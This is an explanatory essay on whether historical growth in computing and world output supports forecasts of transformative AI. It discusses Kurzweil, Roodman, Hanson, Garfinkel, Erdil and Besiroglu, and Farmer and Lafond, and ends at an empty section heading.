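# Does history justify optimism about transformative AI, and could a catastrophe delay it?

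## The claims about progress, shocks and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many investors, inventors and economists expect AI to keep improving because technology kept improving through the wars, depressions and pandemics of the twentieth century. Their critics point to collapsed societies and stalled industries, and argue that a large enough disaster could set AI back by decades or end its development. "Progress" in these debates can mean cheaper computing, a larger world economy or better lives, and people often switch between these meanings within a single argument.

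### The optimistic argument

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives the case its boldest form. He told Fortune (2017) that technology had kept to "very smooth trajectories" throughout the twentieth century, and that neither the Depression nor the Cold War nor either world war had disturbed them. Other writers hold parts of the case without the rest. Assembled in full, it goes like this:

1. Technology and the economy kept growing through two world wars, the Great Depression and several pandemics.
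2. A trend that survived all of that will probably survive the next shock, meaning the next sudden event from outside that disturbs it.
3. AI belongs to the same trend, since it feeds on cheaper computing and on investment, so AI will keep improving.
4. A war or a crash may interrupt the work, but later growth makes up the lost ground, or most of it.
5. AI that keeps improving will sooner or later become transformative.
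6. Earlier technologies left people richer and healthier in spite of many warnings, and transformative AI will do the same.
7. Therefore transformative AI will arrive, at worst a little late, and it will be good.

The usual evidence for unbroken growth is a chart of computing prices. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), the technology investor Steve Jurvetson shows how much computation an inflation-adjusted dollar has bought since the days of the 1890 US census. The amount has risen by a factor of about ten billion billion, and Jurvetson sees no meaningful change in the trend during the Depression or the world wars. In Kurzweil's explanation, which Fisher and Severini (2025) summarize in *Making AI Inevitable*, any single technology follows an S-curve that starts slowly, rises fast and levels off. But a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, as transistors did from vacuum tubes,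 so overall growth stays exponential.

The line is less smooth than it looks. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the growth of computer performance around World War II. The break may well help the optimists, because growth seems to have sped up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the doubling time of computer power at three years early in the twentieth century and two years in the middle of it.

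The economist Tyler Cowen cites recent busts to support the claim that shocks do little harm. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and builders kept building homes after the housing crash. Cowen accepts that one or more AI companies might go bankrupt, but argues that the foundation under the models would still exist and grow. This is a modest claim about what survives a financial crisis, and it gives no reason to expect the same after a war that destroys factories.

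The case for good results is weaker. At a talk in October 2025, reported by MIT News in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil called the threats from AI real and concluded, "We are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks." He denied only that failure is certain, which is not a reason to expect success. Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, argues instead from failed prophecies, such as a 1946 warning by a committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would destroy civilization.

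### Three claims that come apart

The argument consists of three claims: that progress will continue, that shocks will only delay it, and that its results will be good. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is optimistic about the pace of AI but frightened by where it leads. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls phoning the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right.

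Surveys also treat these claims separately, but people who cite the surveys often merge them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) polled 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But respondents had to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", so their answers cannot show that shocks are harmless. A similar question about automating every occupation did not include that assumption, and the combined forecast was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates differ so much. They mention expected disruption as one conceivable reason, along with differences in wording and interpretation.

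The same researchers were ambivalent about whether the results would be good. While 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

A careful optimist can also make a forecast conditional on continued progress. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kurzweil treats accelerating progress as a law that reaches back to the Big Bang, while Bostrom says that a radical transformation of humanity requires current technological trends to continue. Bostrom thinks they probably will, but says nobody can guarantee it in advance.

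### The counterargument

In the same form, the reply runs:

1. The past contains collapses and broken trends as well as recoveries, and nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics could produce shocks larger than any so far.
2. Surviving small shocks is weak evidence about surviving large ones.
3. AI depends on a few chip factories and a great deal of money, so it can stall while the rest of technology advances.
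4. A shock can slow growth for good, or destroy the people and institutions that produced it, and then nothing makes up the lost ground.
5. AI that keeps improving may still change the economy slowly.
6. Good outcomes so far do not prove that the risks were small, and a technology able to transform the world may also be able to wreck it.
7. Therefore transformative AI may come decades late or never, and may do great harm if it comes.

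Adam Salisbury defends the point about risk in Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* by asking what else could have happened. A rerun of the Cold War could have ended humanity, whereas no rerun of the Thirty Years' War could have, however unlucky, because the armies lacked the means. In October 1962 one of three officers aboard a Soviet submarine near Cuba refused to approve the launch of a nuclear weapon, and Salisbury thinks all-out war would very likely have followed if he had agreed. Miron counts the warning about nuclear weapons as one that failed, but on Salisbury's account it nearly came true. The rise in life expectancy over the same decades cannot settle which of them is right.

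In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that various events would derail transformative AI. They used a demanding definition, AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and a deadline of 2043. They gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. Multiplying these gives 60%, so on their estimates such shocks had about a two in five chance of making AI miss the deadline. They also gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation and 90% for avoiding a delay that AI itself causes. Including these lowers the chance of avoiding all five to 38%.

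Even so, shocks explain little of their pessimism. Their final estimate was 0.4%, and removing wars, pandemics and depressions would raise it only to about 0.7%. Most of the rest came from technical guesses made before the advances of the next three years, such as a 16% chance that running the AI would become cheap enough. They also count AI as "derailed" if it arrives after 2043, even in 2045.

### What counts as transformative

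The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Other definitions are looser. Allan Dafoe's requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and Michael Horowitz's covers anything between AI limited to a narrow task and superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the two revolutions set a demanding standard. Electricity and the internal combustion engine greatly changed daily life, but neither alone changed the nature of civilization as farming did, or altered the long-run trends in health, income and energy use as industrialization did.

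Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term, is defined by its abilities and refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The two could arrive many years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of "economic skeptics", some of whom expect AGI soon but don't expect economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

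The definition is also awkward for anyone who argues from steady trends. Ordinary modern growth of 3% a year doubles an economy about every 23 years, and transformation means leaving that path. So the optimist predicts that the trend in computing will hold but the trend in world output will break. Karnofsky sees no contradiction. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he argues that growth over thousands of years looks like either gradual acceleration or a series of ever faster phases, and that constant growth isn't the historical norm on either reading.

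As of December 2026, AI has spectacular abilities but has not yet transformed world output. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, with AI investment offsetting the energy shock from a war in the Middle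 East. AI companies are also deliberately delaying some of their own work. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

### Forecasting from past cases

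Anyone who forecasts from history has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. An outside view is a forecast that starts from base rates and sets aside the details of the case.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, supposed that a severe depression comes once in 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in any 20. They then guessed that such a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying transformative AI past 2043, which gives a 5% chance of derailment. Only the 10% is a base rate, because the 50% is a judgment about how depressions affect AI and can't be found by counting depressions. Miron's reference class is past predictions of doom, and a different class could give a very different answer.

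### Four responses to a shock

How long a shock delays progress depends on how growth proceeds afterwards. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, so that it would reach 32 times its starting value in year 5 and 1,024 times in year 10, but a shock strikes in year 5.

With full catch-up, the quantity falls, then grows faster than usual until it is back on its old path. It still reaches 1,024 in year 10, so the shock causes no delay. Statisticians call such a series trend-reverting. If half of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, closes each year, a loss of one doubling shrinks to a half after one year, a quarter after two and 1/32 after five, which is about eleven days of growth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil claims that the economy recovers this way, writing that after each recession or depression it "snaps back" to where it would have been.

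Suppose instead that the shock halves the quantity, from 32 to 16, and yearly doubling then resumes. The quantity reaches 1,024 in year 11. This is a level loss, and it delays every later milestone by one year. A series in which every shock has a permanent effect like this is a random walk with drift. It grows on average, but each year's growth starts from wherever the last year ended, so the series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend.

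Kurzweil's own equations behave like this. In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The equation's solution is exponential growth. If half of W is destroyed, growth resumes from the lower level and W stays permanently one doubling behind its earlier path. A return to that path therefore requires that the knowledge survive. That is plausible in a recession, which leaves engineers idle and factories standing, but much less plausible in a disaster that kills the engineers.

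A drop in the growth rate is worse. If the quantity doubles only every two years from year 5 onward, the remaining five doublings take ten years, and the quantity reaches 1,024 in year 15, five years late. The delay also keeps growing, so a milestone due in year 20 arrives in year 35. Government decisions can have this effect on a single industry. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, where new construction all but stopped after 1978 while the rest of society progressed.

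Collapse destroys the people, institutions or knowledge that produced the growth. The quantity that was growing may fall to almost nothing and stay there until someone rebuilds the means of producing it. That might take centuries or never happen, and doubling times can't be used to estimate how long it would take.

For a level loss the arithmetic is exact. If a shock destroys a fraction of the quantity, what remains must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − fraction lost) to get back to where it was. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of doublings required, so:

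delay = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − fraction lost))

| Fraction lost | Delay if the quantity doubles yearly | Delay if it grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 weeks | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 23 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 78 years |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 156 years |

The same 90% loss sets progress back a little over three years in one column and a lifetime in the other. People who think about computing and people who think about whole economies can therefore agree on how much a disaster would destroy but disagree on how long it would delay progress.

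But the formula assumes that growth resumes at once and at the old rate, which is the point in dispute. Computing depends on factories, power stations and investors. If a war destroyed 90% of the world's computers but left everything else intact, recovery might take about three years. If it also destroyed 90% of the economy that supports them, yearly doubling might not resume until the economy recovered, and the delay could be closer to the 78 years in the other column.

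## World economic output over twelve thousand years

The 3% column of the table above is based on a constant growth rate, but the world economy's growth rate has risen over thousands of years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. If world output follows that pattern, transformative AI would continue a very old trend, and the record that optimists cite would include the Black Death and the fall of Rome as well as two world wars. But the evidence for the pattern depends on estimates for times when nobody measured output, and the acceleration stopped around 1960.

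### Estimating output before anyone measured it

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. For ancient times, economists estimate it by multiplying the population by a guess at output per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

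Demographers estimate ancient populations from censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from the number of people that a given kind of farming can feed. Published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because demographers have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures are widely used, jokingly admitted to occasionally making numbers up, in a passage that Roodman quotes in a plain-language account for the funder Open Philanthropy.

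Income data are even sparser. Roodman filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income per person rose whenever population rose. This probably gets the direction of change wrong for the Black Death. Historians think European incomes rose after the plague, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. The error has little effect on GWP, since most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800 and GWP before then depended mostly on population.

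One historical database puts the possible error in estimates of world population at 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Even these margins may be too small. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace the early population figures that the economist Michael Kremer used in a classic 1993 paper. As far as Garfinkel could tell, all the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer and Roodman both took those figures from McEvedy and Jones.

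### How growth could feed on itself

Kremer's paper gives the usual explanation for accelerating growth. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plow. Better ideas raise output. For most of history, extra output supported a larger population instead of making each person richer, and the larger population had ideas faster still.

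Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles each input by adding one unit. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. After one more generation, each input is 42 and output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

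Textbook models assume away this acceleration. In Robert Solow's model, the best known, technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the society is, which produces steady growth. When Roodman let technology and population depend on output, as the other inputs already did, steady growth almost disappeared, and the model economies typically either took off or decayed. Theory therefore gives little reason to treat 3% annual growth as natural, though it can't show that growth actually accelerated for twelve thousand years.

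### An equation that reaches infinity

At the core of Roodman's model is a short equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes 0.683 times as long as the one before.

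The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. On this pattern the next takes 13 years, and those after it take 9, 6 and 4. The list never ends, but its sum is finite:

19 × 0.683/(1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years

By about 2060, then, the economy would have doubled infinitely many times. Calculus gives the same result. The solution of the equation is

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the current date and T is a fixed date in the future. As t approaches T the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, y grows without limit.

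Roodman's full model adds depreciation and random shocks. Fitted to the whole series, it gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060. The sum of doublings gives a date later than 2047 because recent growth has been slower than the fitted curve. Without the shocks, the model's growth rate equals 1/(B × years left until 2047). This formula gives 6.5% a year for 2019, when 28 years were left, but growth averaged 3.7% over the previous 19 years. For 2026 it gives almost 9%, nearly three times the growth that forecasters expected.

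Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and the sun supplies a limited flow of energy. The equation must therefore stop applying at some point before T. Roodman reads it as a warning that the economy is unstable in both directions. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then fell to almost nothing when the resources ran out.

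### What the simulations imply about shocks

To see how much chance matters, Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times, with different random shocks each time. Among 20 such histories, one took off by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. In this model, bad luck can delay an economic explosion by thousands of years, but the chance that one would never happen was about one in 100 million.

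The delays were so long because early growth was so slow. In the equation, growth depends only on current output, so a shock that halves the economy delays it by the time its last doubling took. In the farming era, that was centuries. In 2019, such a shock would have returned output to its 2000 level, a delay of 19 years. A 90% loss would have returned it to its level around 1960 and delayed every later milestone by about 60 years. These delays are somewhat shorter than the 23 and 78 years that steady 3% growth gives, but they would still matter greatly to anyone who expects transformative AI within a decade.

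There are good reasons not to rely on the finding that take-off is nearly certain. The model's shocks build up gradually, so it doesn't allow for a single event that destroys most of the world economy at once. It also has only one variable, so it cannot treat a loss of knowledge differently from a loss of output. And the result depends on where the data begin. When Roodman included three rough estimates reaching back to 1 million BCE and used annual data after 1950, the estimated chance that the economy would never take off from 1 million BCE was 97.8%, and only one of 99 simulated histories escaped decay.

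### Separate eras of growth

The model's errors also follow a pattern. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts took the earlier industrial growth into account. The four data points since 1990 were all lower than predicted. If one equation governed the whole period, overestimates and underestimates would be mixed at random. Three large underestimates in a row suggest that industrialization was a break with the past, and the recent overestimates suggest another break.

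Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already proposed a history made of breaks. According to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, growth is roughly constant within an era, until a much faster way of growing becomes large enough to dominate the economy. Hanson's preferred version has three eras:

| Era | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
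|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the model treats the transition from farming to industry as very gradual. In 2000 the economy was doubling about every 15 years, and Hanson took this to be the middle of that transition, with faster growth still to come. Growth has slowed instead, and output now takes about 23 years to double.

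Hanson's curves have an average error of less than 2%, against 10% for a simple superexponential curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curves have eight adjustable numbers, and a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better. The simpler version of Hanson's model, which adds exponential curves together, needed a fourth era with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

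Growth could still explode even if history is a series of separate eras. In each of Hanson's eras, the economy grew over a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the next jump is similar in size, output would double in weeks, and Hanson thought the change could come within a century. A later version, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time of days. The projection is based on two or three past transitions, and some of the dates it produced, such as 1976 and 1996, have passed without a new transition.

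The two accounts differ more about timing. In Roodman's equation, growth speeds up whenever output rises, so any loss of output slows growth at once. In Hanson's account, a shock within an era lowers output but not its growth rate. One explanation Hanson offers for the jumps between eras is that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. If so, a large enough shock would also delay the next era.

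### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend running back to the first farmers. The most reliable data Garfinkel found, some of them from archaeology, are weak evidence against steady acceleration. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much new ideas contributed to growth before modern times. When Garfinkel fitted Roodman's type of equation only to population figures up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth.

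The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the claim that growth accelerated. On the standard figures, the world population grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much even if the data are bad, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE. But this argument depends on the figure for 1 CE being roughly right. If the population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable 100-fold growth over the earlier period, and the evidence of acceleration before 1500 mostly disappears. Christiano accepted this and thought it left the question more open. Discarding the doubtful centuries also removes some of the evidence against acceleration, and growth after 1500 fits Hanson's eras badly.

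Roodman had tested for bad data by raising or lowering all the ancient figures together, which moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. Garfinkel worries about an error in one crucial figure alone, which that test does not cover.

Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether growth rises in proportion to output, which is the case B = 1. Roodman's main reply was that what matters is whether B is greater than 0, because any positive value makes the equation reach infinity eventually. This is mathematically correct, but it could take a long time. If B were 0.1, the doublings after 2019 would take about 265 years in total instead of 41. A forecast for this century therefore needs a fairly large B, and the pre-industrial figures are too poor to show that B is that large. Roodman is open to the possibility that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all of them are over.

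### The population forecast for November 2026

The best-known extrapolation of this kind has now expired. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a superexponential curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, with a typical error of about 7%. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they jokingly named the day as Friday, 13 November. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that the forecast assumed no nuclear war or other large disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food.

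During the 1970s and 1980s the formula was closer to the truth than many professional projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Population fell behind the curve around 1993. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. In July 2026, WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news article, reported a United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion, with a peak of about 10.3 billion expected in the mid-2080s. Annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

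This happened because women had fewer children, about four each in the mid-1970s and 2.2 now. There was no nuclear war, and food supplies grew. The forecast failed even though its most important condition held. People who argue that AI will arrive unless something terrible happens are making the same kind of conditional forecast, but a trend can also end without a disaster.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

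The fall in births broke the feedback that Kremer described. Higher output used to produce more people and therefore more ideas, but as countries grew richer, families became smaller. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives this as the main explanation for why growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century. The explanation fits theories in which long-run output growth depends on growth in the number of people who can do research. The productivity slowdown after 1973 reduced growth further.

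The break is large. A reader's comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* uses a series by the economist Brad De Long to show that output has doubled about four times since 1955, while its growth rate fell by almost half. With B at 0.55, four doublings should have made growth more than four times faster. Poor countries catching up with rich ones have kept world growth higher than it would otherwise have been, but this boost will end once they have caught up.

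Roodman notes that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth in the richest countries stayed so steady. American output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, although population growth there fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. This steady growth could be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration. Horii (2025) argues in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that the usual models produce steady exponential growth only if the benefits that spill over from one innovation to the next have almost exactly the right strength, and that detailed data do not support this assumption. In Horii's alternative model, a constant number of new goods appears each year.

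Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, grows by roughly equal steps instead of equal percentages. Each doubling of productivity therefore takes twice as long as the last, which corresponds to a B of −1 in Roodman's notation. Productivity is only one part of output, and nearly all of it so far has come from human research. But if the finding holds, the modern record supports neither acceleration nor steady exponential growth.

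### Whether AI could restore the feedback

AI could change this by doing the work of the missing people. When people choose small families, extra output doesn't lead to more researchers, but an economy can still use it to make computer chips. If AI can do what human workers do, extra output can fund more AI workers, which raise output and produce more ideas, restoring the feedback loop. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made this case in a 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, he tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, provided that AI becomes capable enough. Explosive growth means more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu count only growth above the highest level output has ever reached, so a fast rebound after a disaster would not qualify.

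They think the loop would work even though new ideas are getting harder to find. In existing estimates for the United States, a 3% increase in research effort raises productivity by about 1%. That is enough for growth to accelerate if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60%, and it should nearly double output.

Another of their arguments does not depend on new ideas. They took a common estimate of the computing done by a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and found that matching hardware cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If a worker costs that little, an economy that invests 20% of its income can add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. Many countries have saved that share of their income. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computing, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to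 invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expected falling hardware prices to close that gap over 10 to 20 years.

Economists' main objection concerns bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, because the few tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply with an example in which AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people move into the other 10%. With a moderate assumption about how much the tasks depend on one another, output still rises a hundredfold. This is a one-time gain, though, and if it took a century, growth would never look explosive. If AI multiplied the work done on each task by only nine, the gain could not exceed tenfold even with complete automation. Land, energy and a preference for human service could also limit growth.

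Governments might also block the process. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this unlikely and cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints, and Parliament repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect because a spinning machine is far easier to smuggle than a data center. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI is easier to regulate for now because it needs so much computing, but they expect better methods to reduce that need.

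They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, but warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. AI is already speeding up AI research, which is part of the feedback loop, but growth in world output has not picked up. This is consistent with both an economy held back by bottlenecks and one in the first years of an acceleration.

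## Price and performance records of technologies, including AI

Optimists about AI usually argue from the growth of computing rather than of world output. Computing has grown far faster and has not obviously slowed. Records of other technologies are also useful, because many of those technologies improved for decades and then stopped improving.

### Kurzweil's chart of computing prices

Kurzweil claims that computing improved smoothly through both world wars and the Depression. He bases this on a chart, which he presented again in *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer.

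Kurzweil's data contain almost no information about two of those three events. The chart in the 2024 interview starts in 1939, after the First World War and nearly all of the Depression. An older version starts in 1900, but the list of machines in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has none between a calculator of 1911 and an IBM tabulator of 1919, or between an accounting machine of 1928 and Konrad Zuse's Z2 computer of 1939. The line looks smooth across those gaps because it joins the points on either side.

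The Second World War is better covered, with four machines between 1939 and 1943: two of Zuse's computers, a relay calculator from Bell Labs, and Colossus, Britain's secret codebreaking machine. None was for sale, so their "prices" are estimates of what they cost to build.

Plotting only the leading machines also hides bad years. In a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), Jurvetson explained that each dot is the price-performance leader of its time and that other products fill the space below. If a slump bankrupted most computer makers, the previous best machine would keep its record, and the chart would show a gap between dots instead of a dip. Delays are also hard to see. Kurzweil's figures run from 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar in 1939 to 130 billion in 2023, which is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every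 19 months. A three-year halt would eliminate about two doublings, less than 4% of the chart's height.

Nordhaus's separate series starts with calculation by hand. He estimates that performance has since improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison, and that most of the improvement came after the break in the trend around the Second World War. Governments paid for the first electronic computers partly to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, so war probably does affect the trend.

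Kurzweil's forecasts give a further test. An appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* fits this formula to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's price-performance formula has the year in an exponent of an exponent, so the growth rate keeps rising. For 2023 it gives 10^16, his estimate of the computing done by one human brain. The real figure was about 1.3 × 10^14. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that this shortfall of two orders of magnitude appears in Kurzweil's own data, and that his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, makes no numerical predictions about price-performance.

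Kurzweil's formula passes 1.3 × 10^14 in 2017, so by 2023 computing was about six years behind schedule. The formula had computing per dollar doubling about every year after 2000. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, it actually doubled about every year and a half. Growth remained exponential, but the acceleration Kurzweil forecast did not happen.

### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

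In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how reliably cost trends continue. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and tested forecasts on the 53 that had clearly improved. For each forecast, they projected the recent trend forward from a past date and compared the projection with what happened. They did this 6,391 times, looking up to 20 years ahead.

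Their basic model is the random walk with drift, in which nothing makes up for a shock. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then:

this year's y = last year's y + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. The noise is random variation around that average. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast better than the usual trend-reverting model, especially over short horizons. Most of their records are too short to test the two models directly against each other statistically.

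The evidence therefore favors level losses over full catch-up, and the losses tend to grow before they settle. Surprises in these data come in runs, so a bad year is usually followed by another. Farmer and Lafond model this by adding 0.63 of last year's surprise to this year's change. In their model, a shock that raises costs by 10% in its first year ends up raising them by about 16% permanently. The value 0.63 best matches the observed forecast errors, but a direct average across the technologies gives only 0.25, so the true effect may be smaller.

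Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Surprises accumulate, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift. If the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to predict τ years ahead, and surprises do not come in runs, the average squared error is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The unit is the square of a typical year's noise. The τ inside the bracket is the accumulated surprises. The τ²/m is the error in the drift, which matters more the further ahead one looks and less the longer the record is. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

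| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The observed squared errors were about twice what this simple version of the model predicts, so Farmer and Lafond added runs of good and bad years to it.

Their worked example is solar panels. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, so μ was −0.10, and the yearly noise was 0.15, estimated from 33 changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

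1. The expected change in the logarithm is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, which gives a median price of about $0.15.
2. Without runs of surprises, the spread would be 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or about 0.76. Including them raises it to 1.03.
3. A price at or above the 2013 level requires a surprise of 1.7, which is 1.65 times the spread. The chance of that is about 5%.

The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. The spread of 1.03 equals about ten years of progress at the usual rate, so the date when solar power reaches a given price is uncertain by roughly a decade in either direction, even without a catastrophe. Actual prices fell below the median forecast, and by 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt.

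Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more around their trend from year to year. This variation is about 0.76 of the rate of improvement, plus a small constant. On average, then, a typical year's deviation from the trend equals at least nine months of progress, whatever the rate of improvement.

The sample makes progress look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. One was nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in 1965 could not have known to leave out. The records are also short. Only milk has more than 40 years of data, and the chemical prices come from a book published in 1972, the year before the first oil shock. Even in this selected group, progress over the longest horizons was slightly slower than predicted.

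### Records that stopped or reversed

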